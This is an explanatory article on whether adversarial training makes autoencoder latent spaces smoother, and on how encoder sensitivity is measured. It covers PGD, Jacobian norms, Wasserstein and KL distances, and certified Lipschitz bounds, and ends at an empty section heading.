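# Does adversarial training make learned latent spaces smoother? Lipschitz and sensitivity measures of encoders, and the link to generalisation

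## What do "adversarial training", "latent space" and "smooth" mean?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a small fixed limit, to disrupt the network's output as much as possible. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs. Many also credit it with making the network smoother, so that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Some have since applied it to encoders, which compress an image or a text into a short list of numbers, and have credited the resulting smoothness with better generalisation (performance on data outside the training set) and better generated images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes all these claims for the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable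 Diffusion.

### Encoders, codes and latent diffusion

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers in total. An encoder $E$ maps the photograph $x$ to a code $z = E(x)$, and the latent space is the space of codes. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (Yue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16 by 16 grid with 32 numbers at each position as its code, which makes 8,192 numbers, a twenty-fourth of the original. A decoder $D$ maps the code back to an image $\hat{x} = D(z)$. An encoder and a decoder trained together to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ form an autoencoder.

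Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its inputs barely constrains where their codes lie in latent space. In an extreme case described in Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, a sufficiently powerful encoder could map $N$ training images to the numbers 1 to $N$, and a matching decoder could recover every image exactly. This autoencoder would be useless for generating new images, because a code between those numbers, such as 3.5, need not decode to a meaningful image.

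The variational autoencoder (VAE) restricts the codes. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each number in the code. This distribution is the posterior, $q(z \mid x)$, and during training the decoder receives a random draw from it. The loss has two parts, which in the common case (and up to constants) look like this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\left[\|x - D(z)\|_2^2\right] + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

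The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, averaged over draws. The right-hand term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior lies from the prior $p(z)$. The prior is a fixed distribution, the same for every image and nearly always a standard normal. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The KL penalty stops the variances from shrinking to zero and the means from drifting far apart, so the posteriors of different images overlap.

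It does much less for the encoder's behaviour on images outside the training set. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training data are a finite set of points, and that nothing constrains a VAE's encoder away from them, even at the global minimum of the loss. A slightly altered photograph lies outside that set, so its encoding is unconstrained too.

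A latent diffusion model adds a generator to an autoencoder. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, in one variant with only a slight KL penalty, and then trained a diffusion model on its codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added in known amounts. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and denoises it over many steps into a code, which the decoder then turns into an image in a single pass. In the running example, each denoising step handles 8,192 numbers instead of 196,608.

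The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A fixed pretrained network turns real and generated images into feature vectors, and FID is the distance between the statistics of the two sets, so lower is better. The same distance computed on reconstructed images is called rFID. When Yue and colleagues widened the code in steps from 32 to 128 numbers per position, reconstruction improved each time, but generation did not reliably improve. Generation therefore depends on some property of the codes besides how accurately they reconstruct images, and smoothness is one candidate.

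### The adversary and its budget

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would barely notice, but enough to change the network's output a great deal. The output is a label for a classifier, but it can be a whole image for a VAE. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) shows a slightly distorted photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman that the VAE reconstructs as an image that looks like the magazine editor Anna Wintour.

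The obvious remedy is to train on such examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy did so in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on inputs from that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

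$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, though other ways of measuring the size of $\delta$ give other budgets. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. An autoencoder is trained without labels, so Lee and colleagues use the difference between the original image and the reconstruction of the perturbed one as the loss.

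No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection back onto the budget. Say the budget is 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the step is 5, and one pixel value starts at 120. If the gradient there is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and the step moves it to 125. If the gradient is still positive, the next step gives 130. That is 10 levels from the start and over budget, so the projection sets the value to 128, the nearest one allowed. Should the gradient now turn negative, the value drops to 123, which is within budget, and the projection does nothing. All 196,608 values of the image move in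 this way at once. Lee and colleagues use this budget, about this step size and ten steps per image.

PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search misses little, though it can't exclude isolated worse points. Measurements with PGD therefore tend to overestimate robust accuracy, which is accuracy on adversarially perturbed test inputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs.

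"Adversarial training" also refers to a different procedure, used in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A second network, the discriminator, scores how real an image looks, and the generator is trained to produce images that score well. Lu's textbook and much of the GAN literature use the term this way. Many image autoencoders are also trained with a discriminator. Rombach and colleagues use one that scores small patches, Yue and colleagues add a GAN loss to the reconstruction loss, and the VAE that Lee and colleagues start from includes an adversarial loss too. "Adversarial autoencoders", as *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017) explains, apply the GAN loss to the codes so that their overall distribution matches the prior. None of this involves perturbed inputs or a budget, so an adversarial loss alone does not make an autoencoder adversarially trained in the sense used here.

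### Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

The standard way to make "small change in, small change out" exact is the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

This condition is demanding because it covers every pair of inputs, including pairs of images of random static that no camera would produce. The local Lipschitz constant at a point $x$ restricts the comparison to inputs $x'$ within some radius $r$ of $x$. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this for classifiers, applying the bound to each class score separately.

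The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at one point. For the running example it has 8,192 rows and 196,608 columns, or about 1.6 billion entries. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any input direction. When distances are measured in the ordinary way, the local Lipschitz constant approaches this norm as the radius shrinks to zero. A bound on the derivative everywhere gives a global constant. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that a denoising map has a global constant of at most 1, because its derivative never exceeds 1 in size.

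For example, the function $f(x) = x^2$ has derivative 6 at $x = 3$. Its local Lipschitz constant there is 7 at radius 1 and 6.1 at radius 0.1, and its global constant is infinite because the curve keeps getting steeper. So a statement that a network "is Lipschitz" is not very informative without the radius and the norm. The norm matters because, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a change of 8 levels in every pixel value of the example photograph has size 0.03 when measured by the largest single change and about 14 when measured by Euclidean distance.

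### Three things that go by "smooth latent space"

An encoder is smooth if a small change in the input moves the code only a little. *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) tests this by adding noise to a crystal structure and measuring how far its code shifts. Cemgil and colleagues use the same sense when they attribute adversarial examples to a representation with a large Lipschitz constant. For a VAE, the posterior's variance also matters, because a shift in the mean has less effect when the distribution is wide. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) identifies small encoder Jacobians and larger encoder variances as the core contributors to robustness.

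A decoder is smooth if a small change in the code changes the decoded image only a little. Yue and colleagues measure how much decoded images change, perceptually, between neighbouring points on a path through the latent space. Their phrase "local Lipschitz continuity of the latent manifold" therefore describes the decoder, though it could be mistaken for a statement about the encoder.

In a third usage, a smooth latent space is one without holes, where any code a generator is likely to produce decodes to something sensible. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) uses the word this way, contrasting a smooth space with one in which only the exact training codes decode properly. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) test for this in text by encoding two passages, decoding 101 points on the straight line between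 the two codes, and measuring how fluent the results are. This does not test decoder smoothness, because a decoder that jumped from one fluent sentence to an unrelated one would still do well.

These properties can occur separately, even in a toy case. Suppose every image is a single pixel, either dark (brightness from 0 to just under 0.1) or bright (0.9 to 1). All three autoencoders below reconstruct every image perfectly.

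| Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's Lipschitz constant | Decoder's Lipschitz constant | Hole between dark and bright codes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = x$ | $\hat{x} = z$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| $z = x/1000$ | $\hat{x} = 1000z$ | 0.001 | 1,000 | Yes |
| $z = 5x$ if dark, $5x - 4$ if bright | $\hat{x} = z/5$ below 0.5, $(z+4)/5$ from 0.5 up | 5 | Infinite | No |

In the top row, the encoder and decoder are both smooth, but the latent space has a hole, because a code of 0.5 decodes to mid-grey and no image in the data is mid-grey. In the middle row, the encoder is a thousand times less sensitive and the decoder a thousand times more sensitive, so only the unit of the code has changed. In the bottom row, the codes fill the interval from 0 to 1, but two codes on either side of 0.5 decode to opposite kinds of pixel.

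The trade in the middle row is general. If reconstruction is exact, then for any two images

$$\|x - x'\| = \|D(E(x)) - D(E(x'))\| \le L_D \, L_E \, \|x - x'\|,$$

so the product of the two constants is at least 1. Real autoencoders reconstruct only approximately, which loosens the bound, but an encoder that becomes very insensitive while its reconstructions stay sharp must be leaning on a sensitive decoder.

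Trained models show something similar. In *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023), a VAE whose encoder had a Lipschitz constant capped at 1 still had holes, which were used to detect images unlike the training data. Lowering a separate cap on the decoder from 10 to 1 made detection steadily worse, which fits the idea that smoothing the decoder closes holes. This evidence is indirect because it relies on detection performance, not a count of holes.

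Adversarial training perturbs the input, so it acts most directly on the smoothness of the encoder. Because Lee and colleagues keep the decoder frozen, their training cannot make the decoder any smoother as a function of the code. Any benefit to a generator has to come from a change in where the codes fall.

A loss landscape is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change, with the data held fixed, whereas all three kinds of latent smoothness hold the weights fixed. For example, $f(x) = abx$ is the same function of $x$, with the same Lipschitz constant, whether $a = b = 1$ or $a = 100$, $b = 0.01$. But adding 0.01 to $b$ changes the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second. Papers do confuse the two. Lee and colleagues write that adversarial training builds smooth representations and so could generalise better, but the work they cite for the smoothness is about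 visualising loss landscapes, and one of the two they cite for generalisation is about perturbing weights.

### What there is to test

The popular account conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that adversarial training lowers sensitivity. Testing it means estimating how much the output or the code moves, with and without the training, at a stated radius and in a stated norm. The second is that less sensitive models generalise better, which is a claim about an association across models. Generalisation is usually measured by the generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy, on clean or perturbed inputs. A small gap does not indicate good performance if both accuracies are low. The third and strongest claim is that lower sensitivity causes better generalisation. Testing it requires changing the sensitivity while holding the rest of the training fixed.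 Adversarial training is poorly suited to this because it also changes the training inputs and the difficulty of the task.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and two related methods produced the smoothest classifiers they compared, but that these classifiers had large generalisation gaps on both clean and perturbed images.

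## How is an encoder's sensitivity to its input measured?

Yang and colleagues ranked those classifiers by searching around each test image for the nearby input that changed the output most. Other researchers add random noise, compute derivatives, or prove an upper limit on how far any input can move the output. Results from these methods can differ by many orders of magnitude on the same network, so "adversarial training lowered the sensitivity" means little unless the method and the norm are given.

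A toy encoder shows most of the differences. It turns two input numbers into a code of two numbers, and its Jacobian is the same at every point:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A change in the first input comes out three times as large, and a change in the second comes out half as large.

### Random noise

The simplest method is to add a little noise to an input, encode it again and see how far the code moved. If $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $s$ is the size of the noise, the root-mean-square version is

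$$S_{\text{rand}}(x) = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_u\left[\|E(x + s u) - E(x)\|_2^2\right]}$$

Each draw requires one extra pass through the encoder. The method uses no gradients, so it works even when the encoder is a black box.

In the toy case, a unit step at angle $\theta$ moves the code by a squared distance of $9\cos^2\theta + 0.25\sin^2\theta$. Both $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$ average one half, so the mean squared distance is 4.625 and its root is about 2.15. The worst direction, straight along the first input, gives 3. Random noise therefore recovers 72% of the worst case, which is a decent approximation with two inputs but not with many, as the Jacobian shows.

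### Jacobian norms

For a very small input change $\delta$, the encoder is nearly linear, so the code moves by about $J\delta$. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular input directions. For the toy Jacobian, they are 3 and 0.5. The largest singular value, 3, is the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, $\sqrt{9 + 0.25} \approx 3.04$.

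The Frobenius norm is larger than the spectral norm, but it isn't a stricter measure of the worst case. For an input with $n$ numbers,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\|Ju\|_2^2\right] = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{n},$$

so the Frobenius norm is the random-noise measure for tiny noise, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$. In the toy case $2.15 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.04$. It lands close to the spectral norm only because one direction dominates.

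The ratio between the worst direction and the typical random one follows directly:

$$\frac{\|J\|_2}{\|J\|_F/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\|J\|_2^2}$$

The number $k$ is roughly a count of the directions that are about as sensitive as the worst one. For the toy encoder, $k$ is 1.03 and the ratio is 1.4. The image encoder from the running example has 196,608 inputs, but its Jacobian has only 8,192 rows. It therefore has at most 8,192 non-zero singular values, so $k$ cannot exceed 8,192. For any encoder of this shape, the worst direction is at least $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$ times as strong as a random one. The ratio rises to 44 if $k$ is 100, and to 443 if $k$ is 1.

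A random direction in $n$ dimensions has about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any given line, which is 71% in two dimensions and 0.2% in 196,608. Drawing many directions and keeping the largest result hardly helps, because even the best of a thousand draws would typically have less than 1% of its length along the most sensitive direction.

The choice of measure can change how a training method is judged. Suppose an encoder scales 1,000 directions by a factor of 1 and one direction by a factor of 10, and training reduces the 10 to 1. The spectral norm falls by 90%, but the Frobenius norm and the random-noise measure fall by less than 5%. Someone who tested with noise would conclude that training had changed almost nothing, which would be correct for ordinary sensor noise but badly wrong for adversarial inputs.

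Building the full Jacobian of the image encoder would take 8,192 backward passes, one for each number in the code, and about 6.4 gigabytes of memory per image. Neither norm requires the full matrix, because automatic differentiation can multiply $J$ or its transpose by a vector with about as much compute as a few encoder passes. To estimate the Frobenius norm, one averages $\|J^\top w\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $w$ and takes the square root. The standard method for the spectral norm is power iteration, which starts from a random vector $v$, computes $J^\top J v$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the toy encoder gives $(9, 0.25)$ after one round and $(81, 0.0625)$ after two,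 without rescaling.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes the method for single weight matrices. The error after $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest and second-largest singular values. The error shrinks very fast for the toy encoder, but if $\sigma_2$ is 95% of $\sigma_1$, the bound after 50 rounds is still around 8%, up to a constant factor. Stopping early can only underestimate $\sigma_1$.

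Both norms describe an infinitely small neighbourhood of $x$. For example, the one-dimensional encoder $E(x) = \tanh(100(x - 0.1))$ has a derivative below one millionth at the input 0. But it rises steeply around 0.1, so moving the input from 0 to 0.2 changes the code by 2, which is 10 times the distance moved. The Jacobian at $x$ therefore gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant at any positive radius, and this bound can be extremely loose for an encoder that changes abruptly.

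### Searching for the worst nearby input

The empirical Lipschitz constant of Yang and colleagues covers a whole neighbourhood. For a classifier $f$ and test points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i - x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all class scores, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. Ten steps of gradient ascent on this ratio with respect to $x_i'$, each of size $\epsilon/5$, approximate the maximum. PGD uses a similar ascent on the loss. The steps total $2\epsilon$, enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. The ratio is 0/0 at $x_i' = x_i$, so the search has to start from a slightly displaced copy. The search takes about ten forward and backward passes per image.

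The formula contains no label, so adapting it to an encoder only requires replacing $f$ with $E$ (or with the posterior mean, for a VAE) and choosing a norm for the code. The Euclidean norm is the natural choice, because a sum of absolute changes over 8,192 numbers mostly reflects the code's length. Even the Euclidean norm tends to grow with code length, so comparisons are cleanest between encoders with codes of the same shape.

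The norms affect the result even in the toy case. Its encoder is linear, so the radius makes no difference, and the worst ratio depends only on how one measures the two changes:

| Size of the input change | Size of the code change | Worst ratio | Direction that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean | 3 | First input only |
| Largest single change | Euclidean | 3.04 | Both inputs equally |
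| Largest single change | Sum of absolute changes | 3.5 | Both inputs equally |

With 196,608 inputs, switching the denominator from Euclidean distance to the largest single change can raise the ratio by a factor of up to 443. The ratio also depends on the radius. Yang and colleagues use 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.031 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet, so their constants can be compared only within a dataset.

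A closely related procedure maximises the distance the code moves instead of the ratio. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, write this latent-space attack as

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_2 \le \eta_0} d\left(E(x), E(x + \eta)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation, $\eta_0$ the budget and $d$ a distance between codes. Dividing the result by $\eta_0$ gives something that looks like a Lipschitz constant but can be smaller. For $E(x) = \tanh(10x)$ at the input 0 with a budget of 1, the code can move by at most 1, and so the attack gives a ratio of 1. The steepest ratio is 10, and it occurs right next to the starting point. The attack is the better measure of how much harm an adversary with that budget could do, and the ratio is the better measure of smoothness. Papers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

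The ratio the search finds at a point is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant there, because a better search might find a larger ratio. The average over points is therefore a lower bound on the true average. Averaging also hides outliers. An encoder with a ratio of 1 at 99 images and 200 at one other image averages 2.99, about the same as an encoder with a ratio of 3 everywhere.

The formula compares each $x_i'$ with the centre $x_i$, whereas *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines the local constant over all pairs of points in the region. In the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$ around $x = 3$, comparing all pairs within radius 1 gives 8, the slope at $x = 4$, instead of 7. The all-pairs constant is never smaller than the centred one, so an upper bound on it also holds for the centred one.

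CLEVER, a method that Luo reviews, estimates the largest gradient in the ball instead of bounding it. It samples many points in the ball, computes the size of the gradient at each and fits a distribution from extreme value theory, which describes the maxima of samples. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate. The method scales well and is often accurate, but the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a guaranteed bound. It also applies to a single output, such as the difference between two class scores. For an encoder, one would have to sample the spectral norm of the Jacobian instead, which requires a power iteration at every point.

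For a classifier, the margin between class scores provides a natural standard for whether a Lipschitz constant is small enough. Yang and colleagues prove that if each class score has local Lipschitz constant $1/r$ within radius $r$, and the correct class leads every other class by at least 2, then no perturbation within that radius changes the label. Each score can move by at most 1, so no other class can overtake the correct one. An encoder has no class margin, so a code shift of 0.3 could be negligible or serious, depending on the units of the code and on the decoder. For a VAE, the shift can be compared with the width of the posterior.

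### When the code is a distribution

One measures the sensitivity of a VAE's encoder by comparing its posteriors for the clean and the perturbed input. The posterior for an input $x$ has mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The perturbation can be random noise or can be found by a search.

The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. For the Gaussians that a VAE normally uses, it has a simple form:

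$$W_2^2 = \|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|_2^2 + \|\sigma(x) - \sigma(x')\|_2^2$$

The KL divergence, already familiar from the VAE's loss, is the main alternative. For one number in the code, with $\mu, \sigma$ for the clean input and $\mu', \sigma'$ for the perturbed one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{2\sigma'^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence can give opposite impressions of an encoder's sensitivity. If the posterior's mean shifts by 0.1 and its standard deviation stays the same, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 whatever the standard deviation is. The KL divergence is 0.005 if the standard deviation is 1, and 50 if it is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance measures the shift in the units of the latent space, while the KL divergence measures it relative to the posterior's width. Dividing every code by 1,000 therefore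 shrinks the Wasserstein distance a thousandfold but does not change the KL divergence.

That makes the KL divergence attractive for comparing models, but it becomes very large when posteriors are extremely narrow, even if the shift between them barely changes the decoder's output. It also depends on the order of the arguments. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, it is 1.8 in one direction and 47 in the other, so a reported value is ambiguous unless the direction is stated.

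Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, use a distance of this sort for training. They perturb each training point to create a second, fictive point, then penalise the difference between the two representations. For certain parameter choices, the penalty is a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term, which favours spread-out ways of moving probability mass. The same quantity, computed on held-out inputs, would measure the encoder's sensitivity.

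Khan and Storkey derive a version for infinitely small perturbations, which plays the part for a VAE that the Jacobian plays for an ordinary encoder. A random code is $\mu(x) + \varepsilon \odot \sigma(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Its Jacobian is therefore $J_\mu + \varepsilon \odot J_\sigma$, with $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ the Jacobians of the mean and of the standard deviation. Multiplying the transpose of this matrix by the matrix itself gives the squared stretch in every direction. In the average over the noise, the cross terms vanish because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero, and the squared noise averages to 1. What remains is the expected pullback metric:

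$$\hat{G}_x = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

"Pullback" means it carries the latent space's notion of distance back to the input space. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the quantity $\eta^\top \hat{G}_x \eta$ is the expected squared distance the code moves. The squared Wasserstein distance above reduces to the same quantity when the perturbation is tiny.

Khan and Storkey prove that, for a fixed Euclidean length, the most damaging perturbation points along the eigenvector of $\hat{G}_x$ with the largest eigenvalue. Maximising the damage at that length gives $\hat{G}_x \eta = \lambda \eta$, with damage proportional to $\lambda$. This holds only as long as the linear approximation does. The approximation held well enough for a single, barely visible step along the eigenvector to badly corrupt reconstructions of handwritten digits, clothing and faces. However, their attack as written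 moves the input by the step size multiplied by the eigenvalue, so the same step size produces a larger perturbation for a more sensitive model.

Their first robustness score is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat{G}_x$. If the toy encoder has a constant standard deviation, $J_\sigma$ is zero, $\hat{G}_x$ is $\text{diag}(9, 0.25)$ and the score is 9, the square of the spectral norm of $J_\mu$. Halving the sensitivity cuts the score to a quarter, so improvements look larger than they do in the spectral norm. Running power iteration on $J_\mu$ stacked on top of $J_\sigma$ gives the score without building $\hat{G}_x$.

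Their second score is the von Neumann entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$S = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

Khan and Storkey use von Neumann entropy to detect directional bias, meaning that the encoder is much more sensitive to changes in a few directions than in the rest. They read a high value as a sign of bias and a low value as a sign of robustness, which appears to be backwards. Physicists define von Neumann entropy for eigenvalues that sum to 1, and it is then highest when all eigenvalues are equal, which is the case without bias. The toy encoder's eigenvalues, divided by their sum, are 0.973 and 0.027, which gives an entropy of 0.12. Two equal eigenvalues would give 0.69.

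Khan and Storkey don't mention dividing the eigenvalues by their sum. Without that step, the formula mixes the shape of the spectrum with its overall size. If $T$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $H$ the entropy after normalising, then $S = T(H - \log T)$. Scaling the toy Jacobian to a tenth of its size gives eigenvalues of 0.09 and 0.0025, and $S$ is 0.23. Halving that smaller Jacobian lowers $S$ to 0.09, though the imbalance between the two directions is unchanged. Khan and Storkey find that $S$ falls together with the spectral radius and conclude that the directions have become more even, but the data don't support this. The fall could come from lower sensitivity overall. If the eigenvalues were normalised, or their total were fixed, a fall in $S$ would mean that the directions had become less even.

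The eigenvalues cannot be fully even in these models. The digit encoder passes its 784 input pixels through a layer of 32 units before it computes the mean and standard deviation, so at least 752 of the 784 eigenvalues are zero. The normalised entropy would be a more sensible score, and it can reach at most $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ here. The spectral radius has none of these problems.

Khan and Storkey also compute a variant that inserts the decoder's pullback metric $G_z$ between the encoder's Jacobians, so that $J_\mu^\top J_\mu$ becomes $J_\mu^\top G_z J_\mu$, and likewise for $\sigma$. This measures how far the reconstruction moves rather than how far the code moves. Its advantage is that rescaling the code, with a compensating change in the decoder, leaves the score unchanged, but the score no longer isolates the encoder.

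The input side can be a distribution too. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, study robots that encode a short history of their movements to adapt to a changed payload or friction. Their "encoder Lipschitz constant" divides the distance between two average codes by the total variation distance between the two distributions of histories that produced them. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it never exceeds 1. This constant is a poor measure of the response to a small disturbance of a single input, because individual codes could scatter widely around stable averages. Xu and colleagues therefore add a separate condition on the scatter. Their constant can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' constant of the same name.

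### Proven upper bounds

A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful input exists. For a proof one needs a bound from above, and Xu and Sivaranjani note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Practical methods settle for a number that is certainly not too small. For the same input, radius and Euclidean norm, the quantities line up as follows:

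$$\frac{\|J(x)\|_F}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \text{local Lipschitz constant} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

The result of a gradient search also lies below the local constant, though it may be above or below $\|J(x)\|_2$.

The oldest certified bound on a network's sensitivity is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. If each layer can stretch a change by at most some factor, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those factors. Estimating the norms by power iteration takes little compute, but each run must converge, because stopping early would underestimate the norm and invalidate the bound. The bound must also include the activation functions. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, never enlarges a difference, but the smoother Swish can enlarge one by a factor of about 1.1, which multiplies the bound by 17 over 30 layers. Luo, McDermott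 and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, rigorously prove these constants for common activation functions, because earlier work had omitted them or got them wrong.

The product is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Suppose two layers have weights $\text{diag}(3, 0.1)$ and $\text{diag}(0.1, 3)$, with a ReLU between them. Each has spectral norm 3, so the bound is 9. But the second layer multiplies by 0.1 the coordinate that the first multiplies by 3, and vice versa, so the true constant is 0.3. A refinement called SeqLip accounts for the alignment of neighbouring layers. If the relevant directions were random and independent, it would reduce the product by a factor of about $\pi$ at each junction, or nearly 30,000 for ten layers. Luo points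 out that they aren't independent in real networks, so the actual reduction differs.

Semidefinite programmes treat all the layers jointly. The best-known method, LipSDP, follows the difference between two arbitrary inputs through the network. At a ReLU, a difference $a$ comes out as some $b$ between 0 and $a$, and so $b(b - a) \le 0$. One such inequality holds for every neuron. LipSDP looks for non-negative weights on these inequalities such that together they imply

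$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le \sqrt{1/F}\;\|x - x'\|_2,$$

and it picks the weights that make $F$ as large as possible. The requirement takes the form that a matrix built from the network's weights and the unknowns must have only positive eigenvalues, and optimising under such a constraint is what makes the problem a semidefinite programme. The bound is much tighter than the product, but the matrix covers the whole network at once, and the cost climbs steeply with depth. Another approach, LipMIP, computes local constants of ReLU networks exactly for certain norms by turning the on-off pattern of the neurons into an integer programme. It is more expensive still.

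ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, splits the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones, one for each layer, and passes a summary matrix from each layer to the next. Computing time therefore grows only linearly with depth. At each layer, the method takes a neuron's value at the centre of the input region, then adds and subtracts the region's radius times the bound so far. This gives a range that contains every value the neuron can take over the region, which limits the possible slopes of its activation function. For instance, a ReLU whose input stays positive over the whole region has a slope of exactly 1. A narrower range of slopes gives a tighter bound on the next layer, and so on to the output.

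Xu and Sivaranjani's test on a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons shows how much this gains. The product of norms was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, about twenty trillion times the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the region, which was 0.0015. As they shrank the radius from 5 to 1/3125, their certified bound dropped by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015. The Jacobian norm is a lower bound on the local constant and the certified bound is an upper bound, so at the smallest radius the constant is known closely. At the large radii the certified bound stayed far above the Jacobian norm, and these numbers alone don't show how much of the gap was slack in the bound and how much was real steepness away from the centre.

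Certified bounds also agree with attack results. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two digit classifiers of the same design, one normally and one with a penalty on the Jacobian, and both reached at least 98% test accuracy. At each of eight radii the penalised network had the lower average bound over 20 test points, and PGD fooled it less often. This is only one pair of small networks, but the agreement is reassuring because the bound can only overestimate the true sensitivity and the attack can only underestimate it.

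None of this yet applies to the encoders used for image generation. The guarantees of ECLipsE-Gen-Local cover plain fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. If extended to those networks, their certificate could bound the encoder half of an autoencoder separately, because it applies to any run of consecutive layers. But the largest networks in their tests have 128 neurons per layer, while an image encoder takes in 196,608 numbers. The product of norms can still be computed for convolutional layers at that size, but it is likely to be too large to be informative, so a sensitivity figure for an image encoder is normally an estimate from below.

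## What can make an encoder look smoother than it is?

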